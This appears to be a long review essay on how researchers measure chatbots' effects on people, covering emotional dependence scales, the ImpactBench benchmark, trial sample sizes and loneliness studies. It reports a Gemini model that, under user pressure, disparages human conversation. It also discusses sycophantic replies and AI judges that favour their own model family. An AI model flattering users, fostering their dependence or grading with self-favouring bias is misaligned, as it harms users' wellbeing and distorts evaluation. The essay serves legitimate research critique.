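Strauss and colleagues partly blame concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In their view, people with this concern see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it. That may be true of some researchers, but Strauss and colleagues don't test it, and the low cost of studying models would produce the same pattern.

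Companies collect a lot of information from users, but much of it is about whether they liked the last answer. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, argues that developers who train models on such ratings miss slower changes in users' thinking, relationships, mood and sense of control. A flattering reply to someone who has just had an argument may get a high rating and also make that person less willing to apologise.

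Finally, clinicians, teachers and others who know which effects to look for often can't build a benchmark, as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* notes.

### The case for changing what researchers evaluate

AI researchers conventionally call a task solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues want them to ask instead how much better a person can do the task with AI. They argue that because developers compete on the existing tests, the convention steers developers towards AI that replaces workers and gives them little reason to build AI that asks clarifying questions, admits uncertainty or helps users learn. They also cite research in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team less effective, because people found a complex model's behaviour harder to predict.

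Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen. Developers would then use simulated users to compare designs quickly, and run trials with real participants mainly on systems close to release. Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated users probably lack the fatigue, emotions and variety of real ones. They suggest a first benchmark in which participants solve software problems with or without AI. Researchers would also test each participant's unaided skill before and after, so the benchmark would measure effects on people as well.

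Benchmarks plausibly steer development, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show how strongly. They also report that Anthropic classifies 52 percent of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47 percent in 2025, so collaborative use has grown even under current benchmarks. Their proposal would help research on skills more than research on loneliness. It includes measures of learning, trust and users' sense of control, but centres on people working towards a goal. Someone who chats with a companion app every night may have no goal beyond the conversation, and a team score would not show whether that person still calls their friends.

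A broader argument for change distinguishes first-order from second-order effects. A test of AI output can reveal first-order effects, such as a false or stereotyped answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using AI, such as a change in someone's habits or in how a profession works, and only tests that involve people can detect them. Researchers would have to study AI where people use it, in schools, clinics and workplaces. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues give the example of a student who talks to an AI every day for months. Each reply might pass a safety test while the student gradually becomes dependent on the AI.

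This is a convincing argument that somebody must study people, but it doesn't establish how many such studies there should be or whether there are too few now.

### Growth in research on people

The number of studies is rising. Torous and Cipriani (2025) report in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that a 2018 review found only 10 studies of mental health chatbots and that the literature now includes hundreds. Yan and Zhang's initial search for *The Psychological Science of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found about 3,374 journal articles on the psychology of using AI.

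Companies fund some outside researchers through grant programmes and also study their own users. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT published a study that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of users' emotional well-being. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues present the study as a direction for future research with chat logs.

Quite a few researchers therefore study the psychology of AI, but the totals include a lot of work on questions other than its effects on people. Yan and Zhang describe research on advertising, medical decisions and AI literacy, and they list attitudes, acceptance and trust among the most studied topics. Much of that work is about why people use AI rather than what happens to them afterwards.

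Studies of mental health chatbots do measure effects on people, but mostly to test whether a treatment helps. Torous and Cipriani warn that one widely noticed trial compared a therapy chatbot with a waiting list, which almost anything outperforms. They add that the medical literature contains little on the psychotic symptoms that the press has reported in some chatbot users.

Many of the new studies are also small. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviewed tools that use language models to help people track their emotions. Of 45 evaluations, 19 had between 11 and 25 participants and only four had more than 100. A trial with 25 people in two roughly equal groups would have less than a 10 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. A small study can show whether people understand a new tool, but it provides very little evidence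 about whether the tool improves their mood.

Long studies are even rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that little research has followed people through sustained chatbot use, although early examples are appearing.

### Whether the ratio matters

Publication counts are a poor guide to research effort. Suppose researchers publish 90 capability benchmarks that each took one person two months, and 10 trials of effects on people that each took one person 18 months. Capabilities research accounts for 90 percent of the publications but only half of the work, since each kind of research took 180 person-months.

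There is also no obviously correct ratio. Halving capability testing would raise the share of research on people without adding to what we know about loneliness, for example. It makes more sense to ask how much research on AI's effects on people is needed to answer the open questions.

Suppose researchers want to know how three kinds of chatbot affect loneliness in four groups of users, such as teenagers and isolated older people. To detect effects of a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need twelve trials with about 3,140 people each, or nearly 38,000 in total. Replicating each trial once, independently, would double that to about 75,000. Measuring loneliness at the start could roughly halve the number needed. By comparison, 500 studies with 25 participants each would include 12,500 people, spread over many questions. By this rough standard, there is too little research on effects,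 regardless of spending on capabilities.

The imbalance affects developers' incentives. If developers can compare their models on dozens of capability tests but no test of dependence, a change that improves coding and also makes users more dependent will look like a pure improvement.

Capability research is still useful to people who care about users. Rauh and colleagues call it a core part of safety evaluation because it gives early indications of possible harm. For example, a chatbot that can't hold a conversation in Finnish won't make people who speak only Finnish emotionally dependent on it. A large improvement in a model's memory or persuasiveness would be a good reason to start a new trial.

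Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues argue that once experiments have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, researchers can use a cheap automatic test of that behaviour to look for the same risk in other models. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues begin to establish such a link for sycophancy. For emotional dependence or loneliness, researchers would first have to run trials to find out which behaviours to test for.

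## Deciding what to measure

To find out which chatbot behaviours make people emotionally dependent, researchers first need a way to measure how dependent a person is. Most use a questionnaire.

### Defining emotional dependence

A workable definition of emotional dependence on a chatbot is relying on it to manage distress and struggling to cope without it. Time spent chatting is a poor measure of this. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a chatbot for the same amount of time can be using it for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

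In psychology, attachment also has a stricter meaning than fondness. *Human-AI attachment* describes a school of researchers who use the word only if the user seeks out the AI, suffers when separated from it, finds comfort in it when distressed, and gains the confidence to explore the world from it. Most people are attached to a parent or partner in this sense, so attachment to a chatbot would not by itself be a harm.

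| Construct | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Many hours or messages | A programmer who uses a chatbot all day at work and forgets about it at weekends |
| Attachment | The chatbot is a safe haven and a secure base, and separation hurts | A user who dares to try new things because the chatbot is there afterwards, and who grieves when the company withdraws it |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance on the chatbot to manage distress | A user who can't calm down after an argument without talking to the chatbot |
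| Addiction | Loss of control, with use crowding out other activities or continuing despite harm | A user who has tried to stop and still chats all night, although their job is at risk |

Researchers often fail to separate these four constructs. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people do form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90 percent reported loneliness, and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is at most part of attachment, and it doesn't show whether a student could stop using the chatbot.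 Yet a reader who treats the four constructs as one could cite the survey as evidence of comfort, attachment or addiction.

Impram and colleagues also object to grouping very different technologies together. This literature includes studies of animal-like care robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, and we may learn little about bonds with one by studying bonds with another.

Because the records of the review's original search did not survive, outsiders can't tell whether another search would have found better evidence of attachment. The team later checked each source, dropped two and added one it had missed. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a similar view of the terminology from 51 records, but worked alone and also lacked complete search records.

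Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, provide stronger support, since they registered their protocol in advance and published their search terms. They found 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, others separated them, and several defined neither. They then compared what researchers said they were measuring with what their questions were about. Six studies were described as measuring psychological or emotional dependence, but only one used questions that mainly captured it. Four used questions about addictive behaviour, and the remaining study's questions were mixed or impossible to classify.

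One questionnaire in the review included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information. Someone who agrees only with the last statement can get the same total score as someone who agrees only with the first. If a trial raised the average score by two points, you couldn't tell from the total whether users found it harder to stop, felt closer to ChatGPT or had a stronger preference for it when looking for information.

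### Writing or borrowing a scale

In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a scale for Chinese college students from scratch. They wrote questions based on interviews and theories of problematic internet use, then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. This left 20 questions in four groups: loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. They confirmed the grouping in a new sample.

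Chen and colleagues developed their scale carefully, but factor analysis can only sort the questions that researchers have already written. Because they started from theories of problematic internet use, their scale would probably miss any part of dependence on chatbots that those theories don't cover. Dagnino and colleagues likewise criticise most of the scales they review for assuming that problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming without testing whether it does.

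Borrowing items from an existing scale is quicker than writing new ones. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* took five items from a scale of dependence in human relationships and a scale about robots, and replaced the person or robot in them with a language model. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* used a scale that other researchers had adapted from one for smartphone addiction. One study in Dagnino and colleagues' review even took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

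Replacing "smartphone" with "artificial intelligence" in a questionnaire item can change what an answer means. A student might agree with the smartphone-derived scale's item "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" because an essay is due tomorrow. This is functional dependence, which means needing the tool to get something done. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales based on addiction symptoms may confuse it with emotional dependence. The scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* helps by scoring emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control separately. But its example of an emotional item is about feeling "uneasy or insecure" without AI's help, and the student with the essay might agree with that too.

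Restricting the research to companion apps wouldn't solve this. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found emotional effects among young adults even though very few of them used chatbots for company.

Studies can interpret the same scale differently. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes an eight-item scale as covering compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without chatbots. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* uses the same scale but interprets the score only as a degree of reliance, without implying addiction. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so it could not support a claim that a certain percentage of students "are dependent".

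### Reliability and measurement error

A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people answer the items consistently. The five-item scale for adolescents has an alpha of 0.948, which implies an average correlation between items of nearly 0.8, so the items may be close to five wordings of one question. A scale can have a high alpha and still be narrow or measure the wrong thing.

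Another way to estimate reliability is to give people the same scale twice. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.868 for a scale of dependence on language models, but a correlation of 0.697 between people's first and second scores. Either some people's dependence changed between the two tests, or something temporary, such as mood, made their answers on a given day more consistent with one another. Only 55 people answered twice, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.81.

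Random error makes relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose emotional dependence and loneliness have a true correlation of 0.30. A team measures dependence with a reliability of 0.7, and loneliness, using a single question, with a reliability of 0.5. The correlation it should expect to see is

0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

A study needs about 85 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and roughly 240 to detect one of 0.18. If the true correlation between dependence and loneliness is 0.18, a team that studies 100 people would probably find nothing significant and might report that the two are unrelated.

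Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.30 again. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when people answer both questionnaires in one sitting. Someone having a bad day may exaggerate both their loneliness and their need for the chatbot. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, they add 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.12, to the observed correlation. The team would then observe 0.29, which is close to 0.30 only because the correlated errors happen to offset the effect of low reliability. With the same errors, the team would observe 0.12 even if dependence and loneliness were unrelated.

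In a randomised trial, noise in the outcome measure makes an effect harder to detect, though it does not create one. If the measure has a reliability of 0.5, the trial needs twice as many participants as it would with a perfect measure. A month's work on a better questionnaire could therefore cost less than recruiting another thousand people.

### Checking a scale against something else

A scale of emotional dependence should predict something other than answers to more questions, but researchers usually stop short of testing this. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), for example, introduces a 20-item scale of emotional bonds with AI. Scores had a correlation of 0.53 with how much people thought AI helped them flourish. The researchers also tested whether the scale predicted this after accounting for attachment and amount of use, which is a good way to check whether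 a new scale measures anything that existing ones don't. But all the data were self-reports from one point in time, so a general enthusiasm for AI could explain much of the correlation. People with stronger bonds also reported more benefit, so it would be a mistake to use this scale as a measure of harm.

A more demanding test would check dependence scores against behaviour. Researchers could ask people to stop using a chatbot for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, and see whether those with high scores were more distressed or went back to it sooner. They could also compare scores with chat logs, or ask a partner or friend what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. Nearly all the studies that Dagnino and colleagues found relied on surveys, and only one used an observer's ratings.

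### Measuring the AI instead

Researchers can test a chatbot for behaviour that might foster dependence without recruiting anyone. The Center for Humane Technology compares the temptation to measure what is easiest to the joke about a drunk man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Flattery is easy to count in a transcript, but it may not be what makes people dependent.

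Many tests consist of one prompt and one reply, but a few extra turns can change the result. In one simulated conversation in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a user felt unheard by their sister and asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than she did. The model at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed the point, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

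Longer tests need a source of user messages. A fixed script gives every model the same messages but can't adapt to the model's replies, and an AI improvising the user's part may not behave like a lonely person. Logs of real conversations would be better, but they are hard to get and often old.

Researchers also use AI to mark the transcripts, because there are too many for people to read. AI judges tend to favour models from their own family, even when the models' identities are meant to be hidden. This bias is a particular problem for a public ranking of competing companies.

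Researchers also have to consider whether the model they test is the one people use. Most send prompts through an API, a programming interface that bypasses the consumer website and its added instructions and features. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of sending identical prompts both ways. The results often differed, and the websites scored systematically lower. Controlling for known differences did not reliably close the gap. Companion platforms such as Character.AI offer researchers no API, so API testing leaves out some of the products that cause the most concern.

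A reader commenting on the Center for Humane Technology's essay adds that "dependency" and "critical thinking" are categories from English-language psychology, and that harms outside them go unmeasured. The reader cites languages such as Basque and Quechua, whose grammar expresses social relations or sources of knowledge that English grammar leaves out. The criticism is fair for AI benchmarks but less so for the questionnaires, since 17 of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed came from China. Translating a questionnaire only partly answers it, though, because a Turkish or Arabic version keeps the original's idea of what dependence is.

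### How ImpactBench works

ImpactBench, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and other institutions released in October 2026, shows both the reach and the limits of measuring AI behaviour. The team gathered criteria from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to turn them into draft metrics, which experts on the team revised into a final set of 809. Each metric describes one behaviour that a reader could spot in a conversation. A model passes if it shows a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging contact with other people, or avoids an undesirable one, such as encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from their parents.

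For each metric, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns and tried to provoke a failure at set points. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 percent. They did worse on the 15 metrics for emotional dependence, at 62.8 and 35.0 percent. They avoided pet names and endearments only 13.3 percent of the time, and inviting the user to continue or come back only 1.7 percent of the time. It isn't obvious that this last behaviour makes anyone dependent, since a friend who asks to hear how an interview went is also inviting another conversation.

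These percentages do not show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, and experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71 percent of the conversations they checked.

The ImpactBench team tested its judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, more thoroughly than most. Luna judged 240 conversations three times each and reached the same verdict every time in 82.5 percent of them. In 83.3 percent of the cases the team compared, most outside experts agreed with Luna's verdict. A review of 445 AI benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which the team cites, found that only 16 percent came with any statistical testing and that about a fifth never defined what they measured.

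The experts agreed less with one another. Two experts gave the same rating only 44 percent of the time when judging whether a model had properly supported a learner. Reviewers said the example conversations adequately tested a metric in 20 of 33 assessments. A more accurate judge would not help, because people haven't settled what the right verdict is.

The ranking also has a possible conflict of interest. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, and it came second to GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, on both kinds of metric. The two may well have behaved best, but a judge with a bias towards its own family could produce the same order. The team checked whether the ranking changed when it weighted the benchmarks differently. Having a model from another company mark the same transcripts would address the possible bias in the judge.

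Nobody has yet checked ImpactBench scores against outcomes in people. The team says the benchmark measures proxies and leaves their link to outcomes for future research. An informative test would be to take one model, change a single behaviour such as the use of endearments, and randomly assign people to the two versions. Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments followed this approach. It would be less informative to give people different models for several months and see whether those with low-scoring models became more dependent, because the models would also differ in many other ways. A comparison across ten models would also have only ten data points, however many people took part, so the correlation between score and outcome would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

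### Psychological competence

Marcos Economides and colleagues propose a broader target, psychological competence, in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*. They define it as an AI system's ability to respond to a user's situation in ways that support accurate reasoning, emotional stability and independent decisions. They divide it into sensitivity to context, emotional responsiveness, social cognition (how the AI's manner affects its perceived authority), influence on behaviour, and sensitivity to the user's age and vulnerability.

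In one example, a user assumes that someone in a conflict acted with malice. One AI system accepts the assumption and recommends a confrontation. The other acknowledges the user's feelings, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision to the user. Both replies might pass a test for factual errors or forbidden content.

Economides and colleagues suggest using AI judges before release, expert panels during use, and questionnaires to follow users over time. Their paper contains no benchmark or data, and they acknowledge that only outcomes in people can validate the simpler tests. Several of them have roles in businesses or consultancies connected with AI or behavioural science, which is a reason for outsiders to develop the idea.

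The concept of competence is so broad that a single score would hide trade-offs within it. For example, a reassuring reply might make a user calmer but less likely to think a decision through, which would raise emotional stability and lower independence. A single dependence score similarly hides the difference between relying on a friend and having a compulsion. ImpactBench's narrow metrics make such trade-offs visible, but they leave readers with 809 results to interpret. Scoring the five domains separately would be a reasonable compromise, provided that each score predicted some outcome in users.

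### When to settle on a common measure

A shared scale would make results easier to combine, but researchers have too many to choose from. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) cites three other scales of dependence on chatbots, language models or generative AI from 2025 alone. Converting scores to standard deviations puts them in the same units, but an average of compulsion in one trial and friendship in another has no clear meaning. Agreement on topics, such as the seven research areas from Chapel Hill, still leaves researchers to choose a scale.

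Settling on a measure too early also causes problems, as one scale in Dagnino and colleagues' review illustrates. Five other studies adopted it as a measure of dependence on AI, which made them look comparable but didn't make the scale a better measure of dependence. Its components include concern about performance, the need to keep up an up-to-date image and the fear of becoming obsolete, so someone worried about their career could score high without ever confiding in a chatbot. In one of the five studies, the dependence questions also overlapped heavily with those on anxiety about AI, so the two scores would correlate partly because the questions were similar.

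The risk grows once companies start competing on a measure. ImpactBench publishes "nutrition labels" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- for a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. A company could improve its grade by training a model to stop using pet names, but nobody knows whether that would make its users less dependent.

It is too early to choose a permanent scale for emotional dependence, but researchers could agree on a provisional one. It should score emotional reliance separately from functional reliance and loss of control, and at least one study should have validated it against people's behaviour. If researchers published people's answers to each question, others could recalculate the scores when the definition improved. To replace the scale later, a team could give the old and new scales to a few hundred people and work out how the scores relate, so that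 earlier trials would remain usable.

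## Designing and repeating studies while the AI changes

Even with a usable measure of loneliness or dependence, researchers still have to show that the AI caused any change they find. Random assignment is the best way to do this, but it supports causal conclusions only about the comparison that the researchers randomised. Most trials also produce correlations, which can attract more attention than the main result.

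### The MIT–OpenAI studies

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants had 31,857 conversations in total and answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

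OpenAI describes the trial as a way to learn how particular features, such as the model's personality, affect people. In the October 2025 revision of their paper on the trial, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the conditions they had assigned, but they found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

That second finding is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to light or heavy use. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

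Adjusting for time spent chatting can also turn a randomised comparison into a correlational one. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) summarised the trial earlier, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and reported that voice went with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration". But the assigned version may affect how long people chat. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, lonely people chat for hours in either format, and sociable people do so only if they can talk aloud. Among the people who chat for hours, the voice group then includes sociable people and the text group doesn't, so voice seems to protect heavy users from loneliness. According to the project page, MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, "both model and user behaviors can influence" outcomes. The revised paper's evidence for this is weaker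 for the model than for the user, and even for the user it is only correlational.

Phang and colleagues also studied everyday use of ChatGPT. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of its Advanced Voice Mode for three months and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for features such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name. They also received 4,076 replies to a survey.

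Most people in these samples used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey probably missed many people who used only voice, because it appeared on the ChatGPT website while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

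In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs that the researchers looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. These users had chosen voice themselves, perhaps because they wanted company, so the difference doesn't show that voice makes people emotionally involved. In the trial, which assigned voice at random, it had no significant effect on dependence. The two results don't contradict each other, since one is about what people say to a chatbot and the other is about how they feel weeks later.

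Emotional use is concentrated in a small group of users, which makes trials harder to plan. If one user in fifty has a strongly emotional relationship with a chatbot, a random sample of 981 people will contain about twenty such users, too few to study separately.

### How many people a trial needs

A useful rule is that a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have 80 percent power, where d is the true effect in standard deviations. With n people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about √(2/n). The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For it to do so 80 percent of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

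n = 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 16/d²

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. It needs 64 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5, 400 for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1.

Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each version of ChatGPT, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two versions. Between two of the nine smaller groups, the smallest detectable difference is 0.38. If researchers adjust for starting scores, and these have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the trial could detect a difference of 0.16 between versions. So the null result is decent evidence that voice doesn't have a large effect compared with text, but the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

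Testing whether an effect differs between groups of users takes many more participants than testing for an overall effect. Suppose half the participants are isolated, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot affects them differently from the rest. Each half of the sample gives an estimate with twice the variance of the full sample's, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, the trial therefore needs 1,600 people in each trial arm, instead of the 400 needed to detect an overall effect of 0.2. Many of the most worrying claims about chatbots require this kind of comparison, because they concern teenagers, isolated people or people with a mental illness.

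### A trial of personalised chatbots

Researchers can avoid an underpowered trial by deciding beforehand how large an effect must be to matter. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) chose d = 0.30 for *Tailored to you*, a preregistered trial from Google DeepMind. They aimed for 380 people per group, more than twice what the 16/d² rule gives, because they wanted 90 percent power and used a stricter test to allow for several outcomes. They analysed data from 992 people, about 330 per group.

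Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, covering topics such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a third group's received no information about them. Users found both personalised chatbots much more personal than the third, as intended. Yet personalisation had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they said they disclosed or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it.

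The null result for closeness makes a large effect of personalisation within five days unlikely. Akbulut and colleagues report a d of 0.08 for the survey-based chatbot against the impersonal one. But they divided by the variation left over within each person's scores, which is smaller than the variation between people, so their figures aren't comparable with the d in most other trials. Judging from the standard errors, a conventional d would be about 0.04, with a 95 percent range from roughly -0.1 to 0.2.

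Akbulut and colleagues attribute several changes to "repeated exposure" to AI. Closeness rose from day to day in every group, and by the end people found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. This conclusion is weaker than the one about personalisation, because no group went without a chatbot. People may also have changed their answers because they had guessed the study's purpose or spent a week thinking about their relationships.

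One result shows how hard it is to vary only one feature of a chatbot. On the first day, people with the memory-based chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the impersonal one (d = -0.35), although it had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suspect this was because they had instructed the model to personalise its replies. Without the first-day measurement, they might have attributed the difference to memory.

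### Why the loneliness studies disagree

Trials and cohort studies of loneliness have given confusing results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had people use the companion app Replika for at least ten minutes a day, while a control group played word games. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* reports Li's preregistered experiment on new students, mentioned earlier. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) quotes Li as having thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student, so the result is unlikely to reflect what the researchers hoped to find.

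In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Those who used it more at the start tended to use it more a year later, and greater use at that point was associated with lower well-being.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Replika or word games, assigned by chance | 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness |
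| Li | 296 new students | A supportive chatbot, a fellow student or a journal, assigned by chance | 2 weeks | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Versions of ChatGPT, assigned by chance | 4 weeks | No significant difference between versions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | Fourteen days without AI or one, assigned by chance | 2 weeks | Slightly less loneliness after fourteen days |
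| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults | More or less chatbot use, by choice | 12 months | More use predicted more loneliness on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | More or less chatbot use, by choice | 12 months | Sustained use went with lower well-being |

Some of the disagreement may only be apparent. Guingrich and Graziano's comparison had about 90 people in each group, which gives a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations if only final scores are compared. Li's comparison of the chatbot with the journal is about as imprecise. Neither trial could distinguish an effect of 0.1 in either direction, the size Zhao and colleagues found, from no effect, so "no significant difference" and "slightly lonelier" are compatible results.

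The choice of comparison is probably the biggest influence on the short studies' results. Li notes that brief conversations with chatbots have shown immediate benefits, and De Freitas and colleagues' positive findings come from short studies. But a person who feels better after fifteen minutes with a chatbot may also feel better after fifteen minutes of anything pleasant. When researchers compared chatbots with word games or a journal over several weeks, the advantage disappeared. Results also depend on the measure. Guingrich and Graziano used a 20-item scale with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and one good conversation is unlikely to change how someone answers that.

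Differences between the people studied are a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it. New students have just left their friends and are surrounded by potential new ones, so texting a fellow student may help them more than it would help a housebound pensioner. Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to Replika whether or not they wanted a companion, while everyone in the Character.AI study had sought one out.

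Duration is harder still to assess, because all the randomised studies in the table lasted four weeks or less and both year-long studies let people choose how much to use a chatbot. If the year-long results look worse, that could be because harm builds up slowly or because unhappy people keep using chatbots. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other changes that short studies miss, such as the novelty wearing off, people finding new uses for a tool and people giving it up. Some of these changes would increase harm over time and others would reduce it.

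The Character.AI results illustrate the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displace human company, since heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the figures would look much the same if people had first lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI. This is a serious possibility, because Folk and Dunn found that less connected people go on to use chatbots more. The estimated effect is also small. A person who started one standard deviation above average on any of the three kinds of engagement would, through continued use, score only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later.

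*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that differences between chatbots matter less than one might expect. In the study, 110 users of AI companions talked once a week to a plain test chatbot, and by the third week their views of it had moved towards their views of their own companions. This is encouraging for researchers without access to commercial apps, but the study looked at how people perceived the chatbot, and similar perceptions don't guarantee similar effects on loneliness. The participants also already had companions, so they may have carried over habits that a newcomer wouldn't have.

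A larger trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit newcomers and existing companion users, and randomly assign each person to a companion app, a general chatbot, word games or a human texting partner. They would measure mood after each session, and loneliness with a longer questionnaire every month for six months. With 400 people in each of the four groups, or 1,600 in total, they could detect an effect of 0.2 between any two groups. A trial of that size would be expensive but well within the range of existing studies. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects on newcomers and on existing users would take four times as many people.

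### Choosing what to repeat

A replication is most valuable when a lot depends on the original finding, the finding is uncertain and repeating the study is affordable. By these criteria, the link between heavy use and poor outcomes is a good place to start. It appears in the trial by Fang and colleagues, in the platform data and in the Character.AI cohort, and it bears on whether companies should limit use.

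Another correlational study couldn't show whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. A better study would recruit heavy users who want to cut down and randomly assign them to start a daily limit either immediately or two months later. If heavy use causes loneliness, the people with the limit should become less lonely than those still waiting for it. The trial wouldn't require anyone to use a chatbot more than they wanted to, a requirement that an ethics board might reject. The result might not apply to people who don't want to cut down.

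This would be a conceptual replication, so if it failed, critics could say that the limit was too generous or that two months was too short. A direct replication is less open to such objections. Li's experiment would suit a direct replication well because it lasted only two weeks and another university could repeat it with next year's new students. If texting a peer helped again, a second team could try older people or a different chatbot. It makes sense to start with a direct replication when the doubt is whether the result was a fluke, and with a conceptual one when the doubt is about the method.

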